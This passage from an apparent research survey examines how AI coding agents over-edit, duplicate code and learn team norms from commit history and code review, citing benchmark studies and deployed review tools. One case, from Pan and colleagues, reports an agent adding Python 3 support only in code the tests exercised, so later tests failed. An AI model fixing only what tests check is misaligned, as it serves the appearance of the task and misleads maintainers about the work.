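The same calculation for the shop's basket shows that the two measures can rank repairs differently. Suppose no test tries a missing list of prices. The repair with the added check then has two blocks, one of which can be removed without failing a test, so its necessity is 1/2. The rewritten version, "return sum(prices)", is a single block, and removing it brings the bug back, so its necessity is 1. The added check scores better on excess edit distance, but the rewrite scores better on necessity. A model could achieve perfect necessity by rewriting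 every function it touches as a single block.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did, close to the figure from Luo and colleagues. The ratio was 1.09 without test files and 0.86 for blocks of code alone. Of the edits beyond the needed code, 61% were to tests, 21% to code, 13% to documentation, and the rest to comments and formatting. On DeepSWE, where the tasks are new features, 58% of such edits were to code.

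Many of the new tests were useful. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small artificial bugs in the patched code of 271 tasks. The agents' tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files and 77% for the benchmark's own tests. A reviewer might still want new tests in a separate change, but counting them as over-editing would penalize agents for something most projects ask of contributors.

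The average necessity of the agents' code was 0.887, compared with 0.864 for the developers' patches. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than the developers, four showed no clear difference, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left more. On DeepSWE, the averages were about the same, at 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers.

By this measure, 11% of the code blocks in an average agent patch were unneeded. This figure is averaged over patches, many of which contain only one block, which counts as needed by definition. When all blocks are pooled, about 26% of the agents' blocks and 33% of the developers' were not needed to pass the tests.

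"Unneeded" here means only that no test failed. To see whether these blocks had any effect, Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that called the changed code with various inputs. Of the 3,559 unneeded blocks they could check, 89% changed the program's behaviour on at least one input, for example by raising or suppressing an exception. A reviewer can't skip those blocks.

A code block can be useful even without a test for it, like the refund check in the previous section. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, only about half of the developers' code blocks were needed to pass the tests.

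### Why the comparison with developers flips

Since tests miss some needed behaviour, Goel and colleagues added a second check for whether a block was needed. They ran the scripts on three versions of the program: with the agent's full patch, with that patch minus the block, and with the developers' patch. If the developers' version behaved like the agent's full patch, the block counted as needed even though no test required it. Under a third check, any change in behaviour when the block was removed was enough.

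| A block counts as needed if its removal | Agents | Developers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails a test | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 |
| fails a test, or changes behaviour that the developers' patch shares | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 |
| fails a test, or changes behaviour at all | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 |

The developers' lead in the middle row comes partly from how the check works. It compares behavior with the developers' own patch, so every developer block with a visible effect counts as needed, while an agent's block has to match a choice somebody else made. This check counted 84% of the developers' doubtful blocks as needed, and 35% of the agents'. The last row removes this advantage, and the agents come out slightly ahead again. But its check is far too lenient as a standard for cautious change, since it would count the edit that turned a line-by-line file into a JSON array as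 needed.

None of the three rows shows who writes tighter code. A figure for the agents alone is more useful. For 45% of their unneeded blocks, the developers' patch behaved like the version without the block, so the agent had changed something the developers left as it was. Some of these changes may be improvements that a maintainer would accept, but Goel and colleagues have not yet had people judge them.

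Averages over all agents also hide large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved almost the same share of SWE-bench Verified, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of pull requests in real projects, found that agents differed more from one another than from humans on several measures of quality and later maintenance. On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code, so choosing the model with the best test results doesn't guarantee that it will avoid unneeded changes.

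The unneeded code was rarely left over from debugging. Only 154 of 3,987 unneeded blocks came from steps where the agent was exploring or reproducing the problem, while 83% came from steps where it was writing the fix. A harness that deletes stray debugging messages would therefore remove very little of the unneeded code.

### Do agents' changes make later work harder?

Excess code matters partly because somebody has to build on it. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, tested this with 100 sequences of three real maintenance tasks from 50 Python projects. Each agent did the second and third tasks twice, starting once from code containing the developers' earlier patches and once from code containing its own. Five systems with two models each gave 1,996 pairs of runs.

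The agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own changes than when they built on the developers'. When success also required the tests of all earlier tasks to pass, the rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%. In 68% of the pairs, the agent's code was already failing an earlier task's tests before the new task began, and only 1.9% of those runs ended with every test passing. Where the earlier tests did pass and the agent had not already solved the next task by accident, its own code was no worse a starting point than the developers' (2.7 points better, 95% confidence interval −0.5 to 6.1).

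Most of the later problems, then, came from earlier work that was wrong or unfinished. The agents could not see the tests used to evaluate them, so a team that runs its tests after every change should catch many of these failures sooner.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether changing more lines than the developers did made the next task more likely to fail, and found no clear link. This is weak evidence that excess lines are harmless, because the analysis rests on 36 failures. For a typical step up in excess lines, the interval runs from a halving of the odds of failure to an increase of about 2.7 times. The experiment also used a single agent for every next task and had no human readers, while the Google data on review suggest that much of the burden of a large diff falls on the people who have to read it.

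### The case against small diffs

Some engineers would object that these measurements reward the wrong habit. Suppose the shop's refund page needs the same rounding as its checkout, and the rounding code sits inside the checkout function. The tidy solution is to move that code into a shared function that both pages call, which means editing a checkout that already works. Copying the code into the refund page changes no existing lines, but later somebody corrects one copy and forgets the other. If each task permits only the changes it strictly needs, the code never moves into a shared function, because no single task requires it.

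Neither measure would catch this. The copied code counts as needed, since the refund page fails without it. The tidying would raise the edit distance, and at least part of it would count as unneeded.

There is good evidence that agents duplicate code. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, gave agents 75 sequences of about five requests each, set in existing Python libraries, with later requests building on earlier work. After the first request, 14% of the sequences contained a rewritten version of a function that already existed. After the fifth, 51% did, while the test pass rate barely changed. The agents had looked at nearly all of the relevant functions they had written earlier, yet the share they reused fell from 84% to 69%. Some increase in the share of sequences with duplicates is inevitable, because a sequence with one duplicate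 stays in the count, and the study had no human comparison group.

*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' and humans' pull requests to popular Python projects. Agents added almost the same number of lines on average as humans (23.8 against 23.0) but removed fewer (16.6 against 25.5), though the paper does not report the difference in removals as statistically significant. For a single project, crewAI, the researchers also measured how closely the most repetitive new function in each pull request resembled existing code. The average score was 1.87 times as high for agents.

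A case from Pan and colleagues shows how a narrow fix can fail later. An agent had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3, which lacks some names that Python 2 provided. The project's developer defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent rewrote only the calls inside the function that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Code added to the project later used the missing names, and 8 of 10 tests failed with the agent's version. The comparison is a little unfair, because the people who wrote the later code already had the developer's definitions. Still, the request was to support Python 3, and the agent had done so only in the code that the tests covered.

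Duplicating code usually makes a diff larger, because calling an existing function takes a line and writing it again may take thirty. Luo and colleagues list rewriting existing helpers as one of the ways patches become inflated. The agents in Ma and colleagues' experiment duplicated code even though their instructions encouraged reuse. So these studies don't show that a preference for small diffs causes duplication. Testing that would require running the same series of tasks with and without an instruction to preserve existing code, and counting the duplicates.

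The minimal-diff norm also allows tidying. Chromium's rule is to keep refactoring separate from changes in behaviour. In the shop example, one change would move the rounding code without altering what the checkout does, and the next would use it for refunds. Reviewers would get two small diffs, and the rounding code wouldn't be duplicated.

This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because somebody has to ask for the first change. An engineer who notices the problem can come back to it next week, but an agent keeps no memory of the run after it finishes its task. So a team that tells agents to keep their diffs small also needs a way for them to propose refactoring, such as a list of suggestions attached to the pull request.

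### Which measure for which purpose

Excess edit distance is useful for comparing models, or two wordings of a prompt, on small repairs. It takes little compute and matches what developers find easy to review. But it requires a known minimal fix, which real issues don't come with. A developer's patch is only a rough substitute, because developers add unneeded code too. The measure is also unsuitable for new features, because nobody can say in advance how much code they need.

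Removing blocks of code to test whether they are necessary works better for whole patches in real repositories, as long as evaluators grade the developers' patches the same way and count tests and documentation separately. This method requires running the test suite for almost every block, and its reliability depends on the quality of those tests. Duplication needs a different measure, such as the share of suitable existing functions that the new code calls. Rerunning the tests from earlier tasks was the simplest check for damage to earlier work in the study by Pan and colleagues, and also the most informative.

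A team may also want to trim a patch before review, without the hidden tests that a benchmark provides. Goel and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In the first, they asked the model to justify every block of its own patch and deleted those it couldn't justify. About 66% of the deleted code was unneeded according to the middle check in the table above, but the method found only 36% of all the unneeded code. In the second, they deleted every block that could be removed without failing the agent's tests or the project's existing tests. This found 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of the deleted blocks were needed, and 11% of the patches no longer solved their task. Deleting blocks this way repeats the mistake of Chesterton's reformer, who clears away whatever has no visible use. It would be safer to have the agent or a reviewer explain these blocks than to delete them.

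## Learning from commit history

Suppose the online shop's code opens a database connection in 46 places, 40 with an old helper function and six with a new one. An agent that reads only the current files sees mostly the old helper. The commit history shows that the team wrote all 40 old calls before last spring, that every connection added since uses the new helper, and that four of the six new calls replaced old ones. The new helper is therefore the norm, and the team has not yet replaced the remaining 40 old calls.

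Commit history records the order of changes, the lines each change removed, and the lines that replaced them. Commit messages sometimes give the reason for a change. In the earlier refund check example, the log would show whether the four "rewrites" were real edits or runs of an automatic formatter.

### Agents that copied the old design

JetBrains' *How We Taught AI Agents to See the Bigger Picture* reports a real case of this kind. JetBrains asked an agent to move several classes in TeamCity, its long-lived product for building and testing software, from an old database interface to a newer one. The code worked and the tests passed, but the technical lead noticed in review that the agent had put the new calls inside the old design, keeping its error handling and data flow. The agent had seen that design throughout the surrounding code and mistook the most common pattern for the right one.

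The team first showed the agent classes that developers had already migrated. This helped, but somebody had to pick suitable examples for each task. Next, the team studied the accepted migrations and wrote down the rules those migrations followed, and reviewers then had far fewer comments. Finally, the team built CommitAtlas, an internal tool that loads commits into a database and uses a language model to describe each one from its message and patch. Agents query it before writing code, for example to find out how to migrate from one interface to another, and receive a short guide with examples and links to the original commits. Because CommitAtlas uses recent accepted changes, it can recommend a new interface even when the old one is still more common.

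JetBrains says agents with CommitAtlas follow local conventions more closely and have fewer pull requests rejected. It gives no figures and doesn't separate the tool's effect from that of the handwritten rules.

### Practising on past changes

At JetBrains, a person had to notice the agent's mistakes. In *Learning to Commit*, Li has the agent find its own by attempting past changes for which the developers' solution is known.

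The agent receives the repository as it stood just before a past change, along with a task description that a language model wrote from the old commit. The description gives the purpose of the change but no file names or hints about the solution. The agent writes its own patch before seeing the accepted one, then compares the two for the files they touch, their logic, their use of internal functions and their style. It records the differences in a skill document, where it can add entries, revise them, or retire those that the accepted patch contradicts. It uses the document when it attempts the next past change and eventually on new tasks. This process doesn't change the model itself, although developers can also train a model on past patches.

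Suppose the past task was to stop the shop from emailing customers twice about a refund. The agent writes a new function that records which emails have gone out. The accepted patch changes one line to send the email through an existing function that drops duplicates. The agent might then write: "Send customer email through the notification module, which handles duplicates."

Because the agent works blind, the document records the mistakes it actually makes and leaves out what it would have done correctly anyway. The document can also capture restraint, since comparing a five-line patch with the agent's sixty-line attempt at the same task shows what the patch's author chose to leave untouched, which the patch alone doesn't show. Of the methods in this section, this one comes closest to the practice under supervision that Naur thought essential.

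Li tested the method on one internal repository, which holds software for training AI models. Out of 2,738 commits, filters and a language model selected 386 substantial ones. Claude Opus 4.6 learned from 24 of them and then attempted seven later changes, with and without the skill document. Two measures compare its patches with the developers':

file overlap = files changed by both / files changed by either

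excess length = (agent's lines − developers' lines) / developers' lines

The agent either worked through the past changes one at a time, updating one document, or handled them in parallel and merged the lessons afterwards. It learned either from all 24 changes or only from those in the same category as the new task, such as testing or concurrency.

| How the agent learned | File overlap with document | File overlap without | Excess length with document | Excess length without |
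|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence, all commits | 80% | 61% | 0.69 | 1.59 |
| In parallel, same category | 80% | 68% | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| In parallel, all commits | 81% | 72% | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| In sequence, same category | 71% | 71% | 1.22 | 1.13 |

In the best setting, the agent's patches shrank from about 2.6 to 1.7 times the length of the developers' patches. In the last setting, the document brought no improvement.

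Seven tasks can't establish much. The agent without the document worked under the same conditions in every row, yet its file overlap ranged from 61% to 72% and its excess length from 0.88 to 1.59. The largest gain appears in the row where that agent happened to do worst. Averaged over all four rows, file overlap is 78% with the document and 68% without it, and excess length is 0.83 with it and 1.17 without it. In one task, the agent with the document edited exactly the right file and the agent without it edited an unrelated one, which alone made a 14-point difference in average file overlap.

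Two language models also compared the patches in pairs. In one of the better settings, they more often chose the patches written with the document for better logic and less redundancy, but the patches written without it for scope and code style. In one task, the agent with the document kept a needless safety check that the other agent left out. None of these measures shows whether the patches worked.

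*Skill Dreaming* (Song, Turner and colleagues, 2026) compares the method with its own on SWE-bench Verified, using Claude Opus 5. The method solved 72% of the tasks, against 83% for the same model without any lessons, but its patches scored highest of all eight methods for resemblance to the project's history (0.49 against 0.38). If that result holds up, an agent can follow past practice more closely while getting worse at the task. However, researchers have little reason to tune a competitor's method well, and other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile with one another.

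### Storing each decision with its motivation

A skill document merges many changes into general advice, which loses the individual decisions. Chronos, the system described in *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), keeps them separate. A language model turns every merged pull request into a card with four fields: a summary, a list of search cues, the motivation (why the earlier state of the software was inadequate), and the solution with its pitfalls.

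Chronos also links the cards. The strongest links join pull requests that changed largely the same files, or where one continued work on files that the other had created. Explicit references and follow-up work by the same author count for less, and shared reviewers or milestones for least. A search finds the five cards closest in meaning to the task, follows links from them for up to three steps, and adds the five linked cards with the highest score:

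score = similarity × e^(−h/3) × (1 + sum of link weights)

Here, similarity is how closely the starting card matches the task, and h is the number of steps. If the starting card has a similarity of 0.8, a pull request joined to it by a strong link of weight 1.2 scores 1.26. A second pull request, one step further along through an explicit reference of weight 0.7, scores 1.19. A pull request that only shares a milestone with the starting card (weight 0.3) scores 0.75. The search can therefore reach a relevant change even if its description shares no words with the task.

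In the full system, two agents each write a patch. One searches the history for design intent, the other for symptoms and for behaviour that the change might break. If their patches differ, a third agent consults the history and chooses between them. None of the agents can see pull requests from after the task's date.

Across six models, Chronos raised the average share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 69.2% to 72.9%, compared with the same models in SWE-Agent, a common harness. With the model MiniMax M2.5, Chronos also solved 51.7% of SWE-bench Pro, where SWE-Agent alone solved 48.3%, and 43.5% of a set of 200 new-feature tasks, up from 41.0%. Yin and colleagues then removed parts of the system:

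| Configuration with MiniMax M2.5 | SWE-bench Verified tasks solved |
|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, no history | 76.4% |
| One agent, searching for symptoms and risks | 77.8% |
| One agent, searching for design intent | 78.4% |
| Full system, cards without links | 79.0% |
| Full system | 79.8% |

The links account for 0.8 points, or four tasks out of 500. The full system's results varied by more than that over five identical runs. Yin and colleagues didn't test two agents and a selector without the history, so some of the overall gain of 3.4 points may come from having two attempts to choose from. The single agents, which gained 1.4 and 2.0 points, are better evidence for the value of history, but their instructions also differed from the baseline's, and each figure comes from one run.

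The links more than doubled the average number of useful cards among the ten returned per task, from 1.24 to 2.87, as judged by two members of the research team on 100 tasks. Yet agents solved hardly any more tasks. One useful card may be enough, or the benchmark's tests may seldom depend on what the cards contain. A count of passing tests also can't show whether an agent left an odd line alone because a card explained it.

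### Raw history or distilled lessons

An agent can also search the commits themselves. With a tool from *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (2025), it writes the commit message it would expect for a change like the one it is planning, and a keyword search returns the most similar real messages. For a single odd line, the usual tool is git blame, which shows the last commit that touched each line. *HAFixAgent* (2025) points out that git blame can't explain missing code, and that it may lead to many different commits when a bug is spread over several places.

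Raw commits preserve the author's own words but take up a lot of the model's input. Distilled lessons are short, but an error in one can affect every later task. A team can reduce that risk by keeping the lessons as plain text files in the repository. *Skill Issue* (2026) notes that people can then review and version them like code.

*CommitDistill* (Chukkapalli, Avula and colleagues, 2026) compared short extracts with raw commits. Its program uses fixed text patterns to pick out sentences from commit messages, such as those containing "must" or "never". It extracted this sentence from Requests, a popular Python library: "When trying to link via intersphinx, a label must be used." (Intersphinx links one project's documentation to another's.) A newcomer who broke this rule would break the documentation build, and the only warning was in a two-year-old commit, with thousands of newer commits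 after it.

When the agent had room for only 256 characters, the extracts contained the answers to nine of twelve questions with known answers, compared with four for a keyword ranking of raw commits. With unlimited room, the counts were eleven and eight. The program extracted only 1,167 items from 25,000 commits, though, and people judged about half of a sample of 40 to be useful.

The advantage disappeared in a harder test. Chukkapalli and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, an older, small model, the one-line subject of each of 200 real bug fixes and asked which files and names the fix would involve. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 2. The average score was 0.70 without history, 0.72 with extracts and 0.73 with raw commits, and none of these differences was statistically detectable.

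History appeared to help on the 102 bugs where the model had scored worst without it, and to distract on the 15 where it had scored best. This suggests that an agent should search the history only when it is stuck. The evidence is weak, because the researchers grouped the bugs by their scores without history and then used those same scores as the baseline. Unusually low or high scores tend to move back toward the average on a second try, even if nothing has changed.

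### Weighing new practice against old

A simple way to favour new practice is to give each example less weight as it ages. In the shop, suppose the forty old calls are four years old on average and the six new ones are half a year old. If an example loses half its weight every year, the old calls count for 40 × 1/16 = 2.5 and the new ones for about 4.2, so the new helper has more weight. If the weight halves every two years, the old calls outweigh the new ones by about 10 to 5, so the result depends on a rate that somebody has to guess.

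Replacements are better evidence than the age of the code. Four commits that each replaced the old call with the new one show which way the team is moving, whatever the rate. A later commit that restored the old call would show that the team had tried the new helper and withdrawn it. History can also serve as a check on norms that come from elsewhere. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it when testing candidate norms.

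Song and colleagues apply the idea to distilled lessons. Skill Dreaming records which pull requests each lesson came from and which versions of the project it fits. When a new pull request arrives, the system can add a lesson, mark a conflict, or extend, narrow or replace an existing lesson. It archives the old version of a replaced lesson, and agents no longer see it. If a team moves its plug-ins to a new registry, for instance, the system archives the old registration steps but keeps the advice on testing plug-ins.

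With these lessons, Claude Opus 5 solved 92% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that Song and colleagues used, compared with 88% when the system only ever added lessons and 83% without any. It is unclear how much retiring old lessons contributes. In one test, disabling the filter for replaced lessons cut success from 93% to 67%, but also disabling the filter for stale lessons raised it to 78%. A system that never retired anything reached 89%.

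None of these studies varied how far back the agent could look while keeping everything else fixed. Song and colleagues grew their collection from 500 to 1,000 pull requests and saw results improve unevenly, but the added pull requests were also newer. How far back an agent should look probably depends on the question. The last year of history may be enough to show how the team writes database code today, but the commit that introduced an odd line matters most for explaining why it exists, however old that commit is.

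### How often commits give a reason

In *What Makes a Good Commit Message?*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022) read 1,597 commit messages from five well-known Java projects. On average, about 56% of messages said both what had changed and why, 28% said only what had changed, 12% said only why, and the rest said neither. The share that said both ranged from 42% to 82% across projects.

These figures are generous, because Tian and colleagues counted a link to a bug report as a reason and accepted messages such as "fix typo", where the reason is easy to guess. Of the 252 good messages they examined more closely, only 50 described an error and how it arose, which is the kind of reason that would explain a strange check.

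Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis (2024) report a much higher figure in *Rationale Dataset and Analysis for the Commit Messages of the Linux Kernel*. They found some rationale in 98.9% of the commits to the part of Linux that shuts down programs when memory runs out. They chose this component because its messages were known to be good, and the Linux project asks contributors to explain their motivation. They also counted words like "fix" and "cleanup" as implying a reason. The result still shows that a project can get its developers to write down their reasons if it insists.

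*Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter test to 63 commits from Tian's five projects. It separated a change's goal (what it should achieve) from its need (why anyone wanted that). It also covered the linked bug reports, pull requests, reviews and code comments.

| Part of the rationale | In the commit message | In any source |
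|---|---|---|
| Goal | 60 of 63 commits | 61 |
| Need | 10 | 34 |
| Alternatives considered | 0 | 9 |
| Constraints on the solution | 0 | 0 |

One commit message in the networking library OkHttp reads "Dropping ALPN support" (ALPN lets two computers agree on a protocol). A code comment mentions a bug in Android 4.4, and according to two bug reports, the feature could crash the program. One report also discusses workarounds the developers considered. An agent that searched only the commit messages would not learn why the developers dropped the feature.

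For 29 of the 63 commits, nobody had stated the need in any of these places. This is a problem for Chronos because every card has a field for motivation. If a pull request gives no reason, the model that writes the card must either leave the field nearly empty or infer a reason from the patch. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their cards may contain errors, and their raters judged the cards' usefulness without checking them against the sources. A plausible but invented reason could do more harm than a blank, because an agent might accept it as the explanation for the code and then remove the code.

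Agents now write many commit messages. *Lore* (2026), a proposal for structured commit messages, argues that agents typically just summarise the diff. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) is more positive, rating 70.4% of 2,823 agent messages as high quality, which generally means they include both a description and a reason. But *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found lower quality for new features and bug fixes, where a later reader most needs the reason. Both studies found that better messages did little or nothing for a pull request's chance of acceptance, so reviewers give agents' developers little incentive to improve them.

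### What no commit records

Commit history records only the changes people made, so it has no trace of the developers at Dell who were too nervous to change the mysterious delay. A line that five people considered and kept also looks the same in the log as a line that nobody read, and that difference mattered most in the refund example.

Rejected options are missing for a similar reason. Normally only the accepted version of a change enters the main history, so an agent that learns from it doesn't see what the team turned down. In the sample of Sun, Saha and colleagues, the alternatives that developers had considered for nine of the commits appeared only in bug reports, pull requests and code reviews.

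## Learning from code review

Suppose a developer adds a cache to an online shop's price lookup. A reviewer objects that sale prices must take effect everywhere at midnight, so the developer removes the cache. The merged code shows no trace of it, and an agent that reads the code may propose the same cache next month. Only the review thread records that the team rejected the cache and why.

A reviewer's refusal to accept a change can also answer questions that the finished code leaves open. In the earlier example, a service returns every customer number as an integer. If a reviewer objected to a change that returned the numbers as text, that would show that at least one person cares about the type.

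### Patches that pass the tests and are still refused

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how often maintainers (the people who decide what enters a project) would refuse agents' working patches. Four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 agent pull requests for issues from SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them which patches came from people.

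The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR used that figure as the yardstick:

adjusted score = share of issues with an acceptable agent patch / 0.68

A model with acceptable patches for 34% of the issues therefore scores 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24.2 points below the automated test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejected patch: it didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was wordy or ignored the project's standards. Unwritten norms can therefore explain only part of the gap. The share of failures for quality alone rose and fell from model to model. Maintainers accepted barely more patches from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Claude 4 Opus's failures were for quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved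 on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality.

METR doesn't conclude that agents can't meet the maintainers' standards. Each agent had one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, no chance to respond to feedback, and better prompting might fix many of the quality problems. Several generations of models have followed the newest one tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be quite different today. The maintainers also worked without the projects' automatic checks and may have recognised some of the old human patches. Other choices favoured the agents, since METR removed their leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers not to insist on tests.

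### From one comment to a rule

A team can turn one review comment into a general rule. Suppose a pull request lets the shop refund everyone who bought tickets for a cancelled concert by calling the bank once per buyer. A reviewer writes: "Don't call the bank in a loop, it blocked us last December. Use the refund queue."

The team first collects the comment, the lines it refers to, the replies, and the revision that followed. Here the author switched to the queue, which suggests they accepted the objection.

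The next step is to filter the comments. Filtering removes "typo" and "why 30 here?", two other comments on the same pull request, because the first matters only to this diff and the second doesn't ask for a change. The comment about the bank stays because other code could cause the same trouble.

The team then has to write a general rule, such as "Code that may send the bank many requests at once must use the queue, because the bank blocks bursts." Including the reason lets an agent see that the rule also covers charges, which the reviewer didn't mention. A narrower rule, such as "Refund cancelled concerts through the queue", would almost never apply again, and a broader one, such as "never call an outside service in a loop", would forbid a lot of harmless code.

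The rule also needs a scope. It applies to payment code, but not to a single refund that a support worker issues while the customer waits. The reviewer never stated that exception, so somebody who knows the shop has to add or confirm it.

Finally, the team tests the rule on later reviews. Suppose an AI reviewer with the rule objects to six of the next 200 pull requests. Developers agree with four, but the other two concern scripts that call a test copy of the bank, so the team narrows the rule's scope.

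*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) describes Kleene, a real system of this kind at the Japanese property company GA technologies. Kleene reviews a developer's changes before other people see them. Language models turned 3,579 review threads into 544 rules for Kleene.

Kleene's most useful idea is to filter out review comments that a model would make without being given a rule. It restores the repository to its state at the time of the comment, hides the comment, and has a model review the change up to three times, dropping the comment if the model raises the same point. In 627 of 974 recorded tests, the model never raised it. Kleene then rewrites each draft rule until an AI reviewer using it catches both the original problem and an invented second example. It doesn't check whether the reviewer also raises the problem where the rule shouldn't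 apply. The shop's team found its two false alarms with that check.

Over 65 days, 464 rules had at least one chance to be used. The AI reviewer cited 56% of them at least once; 42% led to a comment that it did not withhold, and 20% led to a recorded code change. Nobody knows why it never cited the rest, because Kleene doesn't record which rules the reviewer opened. The rules also reached people outside the original discussions. Asada and colleagues traced 180 links from an original thread to a later code change, and in 122 of them the later review ran under the account of someone who had neither written the original pull request nor commented in the thread.

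### How much of a rule comes from the reviewer

A reviewer at GA technologies suggested setting a minimum and maximum for the number of ids in a request. Kleene made this into a rule and added that, without an upper limit, database queries and calls to outside services grow with the length of the list. This explanation is sensible, but it doesn't appear in the original thread. Two months later, the AI reviewer used it to object to a notification inside a loop, and the code changed.

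This was typical of the 12 rules that Asada and colleagues examined closely. Later comments relied on 56 separate clauses in these rules. Only 2 were explicit in the original threads, 38 added something to what a reviewer had written, and 16 had no identifiable source. A model sorted the clauses, and one of the researchers found the sorting sound for 11 of the 12 rules. An agent that reads such a rule can't tell the team's experience from a model's guess unless the rule links to the original thread.

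The researchers also tested whether rewriting the threads as rules was worthwhile. They built 20 code changes around five rules and gave an AI reviewer the rule, the unedited thread, or neither.

| What the AI reviewer received | Problems fully identified, out of 10 | Unwanted requests where an exception applied, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1 |
| The original thread | 8 | 4 |
| The extracted rule | 10 | 2 |

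The raw thread provided most of the benefit. The rule may help more with exceptions, but the differences between rule and thread are small enough to be chance, and some of the exceptions came from the rules themselves, which biases the comparison in their favour. A team could reasonably skip rewriting threads into rules and show the agent the relevant old threads instead, if it can find them.

### Review history in deployed systems

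Atlassian, which makes the issue tracker Jira, took this approach with its AI reviewer. Atlassian's *Code Reviewer already knew the rules. We gave it history* explains how the reviewer looks up the issue behind a pull request, searches for similar past issues in the same repository, and reads their diffs and review comments. In one case, the AI reviewer flagged an unused class in a new change because an earlier reviewer had remarked that a class was dead code.

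During a week in March 2026, code authors acted on 31.9% of the reviewer's comments when the reviewer had no history, 36.9% when it had past diffs, and 41.9% when it had both past diffs and past comments. The 41.9% figure comes from 875 runs, and the 31.9% figure from 7,777. Atlassian doesn't report whether the runs without history also had a similar past issue available. If many of them didn't, part of the difference may come from the teams, since a team that links its issues carefully may also respond to more comments.

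Atlassian also tried adding history from other repositories and reported that the quality gains "evaporated", but its figures are less clear. The share of comments that matched a human reviewer's rose from 5.6% to 8.0% with other repositories included and from 5.9% to 8.3% without them, and neither rise was statistically significant. Adding other repositories did shrink the gain in how many of the human reviewers' points the system found. The better argument for staying within one repository is that file paths, class names and frameworks differ between repositories.

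Google built an earlier system, AutoCommenter, and released it to all its developers in October 2023. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes training the system's model on about 800,000 examples from past reviews, using human comments that linked to a page of coding advice. The model learned to mark where a comment belonged in the code and choose which page to link. Because the training comments cited written advice, the model could learn when reviewers apply written norms but could not learn unwritten ones. Developers resolved an estimated 40% of AutoCommenter's comments.

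Early users complained about advice on Python imports. The advice had changed in 2022, but many training comments were older. Retraining would have taken too long, so the team blocked the outdated comments with a filter. The team also found that 80% of the comments would have been on lines the author hadn't changed, and dropped these because developers rarely act on them.

Newer systems also learn from how developers respond to the AI reviewer. Zhao explains in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that the coding company Cursor turns reactions, replies and human reviewers' comments into candidate rules for its AI reviewer, Bugbot. It activates rules that gather support and disables those that draw complaints. Cursor had generated about 44,000 rules from more than 110,000 repositories. It reports that developers resolve 78% of the problems Bugbot finds, but it credits earlier experiments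 for the improvement up to that point, so the figure doesn't show that learned rules help.

*BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how ByteDance's code review system removes rules that are accurate but that developers ignore, measured by how often flagged lines later change. The lines changed after 31.5% of comments about spelling errors, but after only 11.5% of those about SQL injection, a flaw that lets attackers run commands on a database. Warnings about SQL injection were rare, and some may have been wrong. Still, developers may act on a comment because the fix is easy, so a system that keeps only the rules they often act on could lose important ones. In August, GitHub (2026) announced that developers can now mark a comment from its AI reviewer as addressed, incorrect or "won't fix", which at least separates wrong comments from those that developers chose not to act on.

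### Comments as a training signal

Developers can also train a model directly on review comments. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that Meta fine-tuned models on 64,000 review comments, each paired with the patch that addressed it. The best model reproduced the human patch exactly in 68% of offline tests. However, when Meta first showed such patches to reviewers, reviews took over 5% longer. The model had learned to fix problems that reviewers had already pointed out, which is easier than anticipating what they will object to.

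Training a model to write the objections itself requires better data than most projects have. Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, read 383 pairs of a diff and a comment from a widely used dataset. They judged 184 of them, or 48%, unsuitable for teaching a model to write useful comments from a diff. Of those 184 comments, 98 didn't ask for a change, 25 were unclear, and 61 depended on something outside the diff.

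Those 61 comments may be the most valuable ones for a team trying to record its unwritten norms, because they draw on knowledge that isn't in the changed lines, though this also makes them noise for a model given only the diff. Kleene's filter would tend to keep them, since a model is unlikely to reproduce them unaided. The method in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025) may do the opposite. A model writes its own version of the perfect comment and can use it as a reference when grading the human one, which could penalise a reviewer for using knowledge the model lacks.

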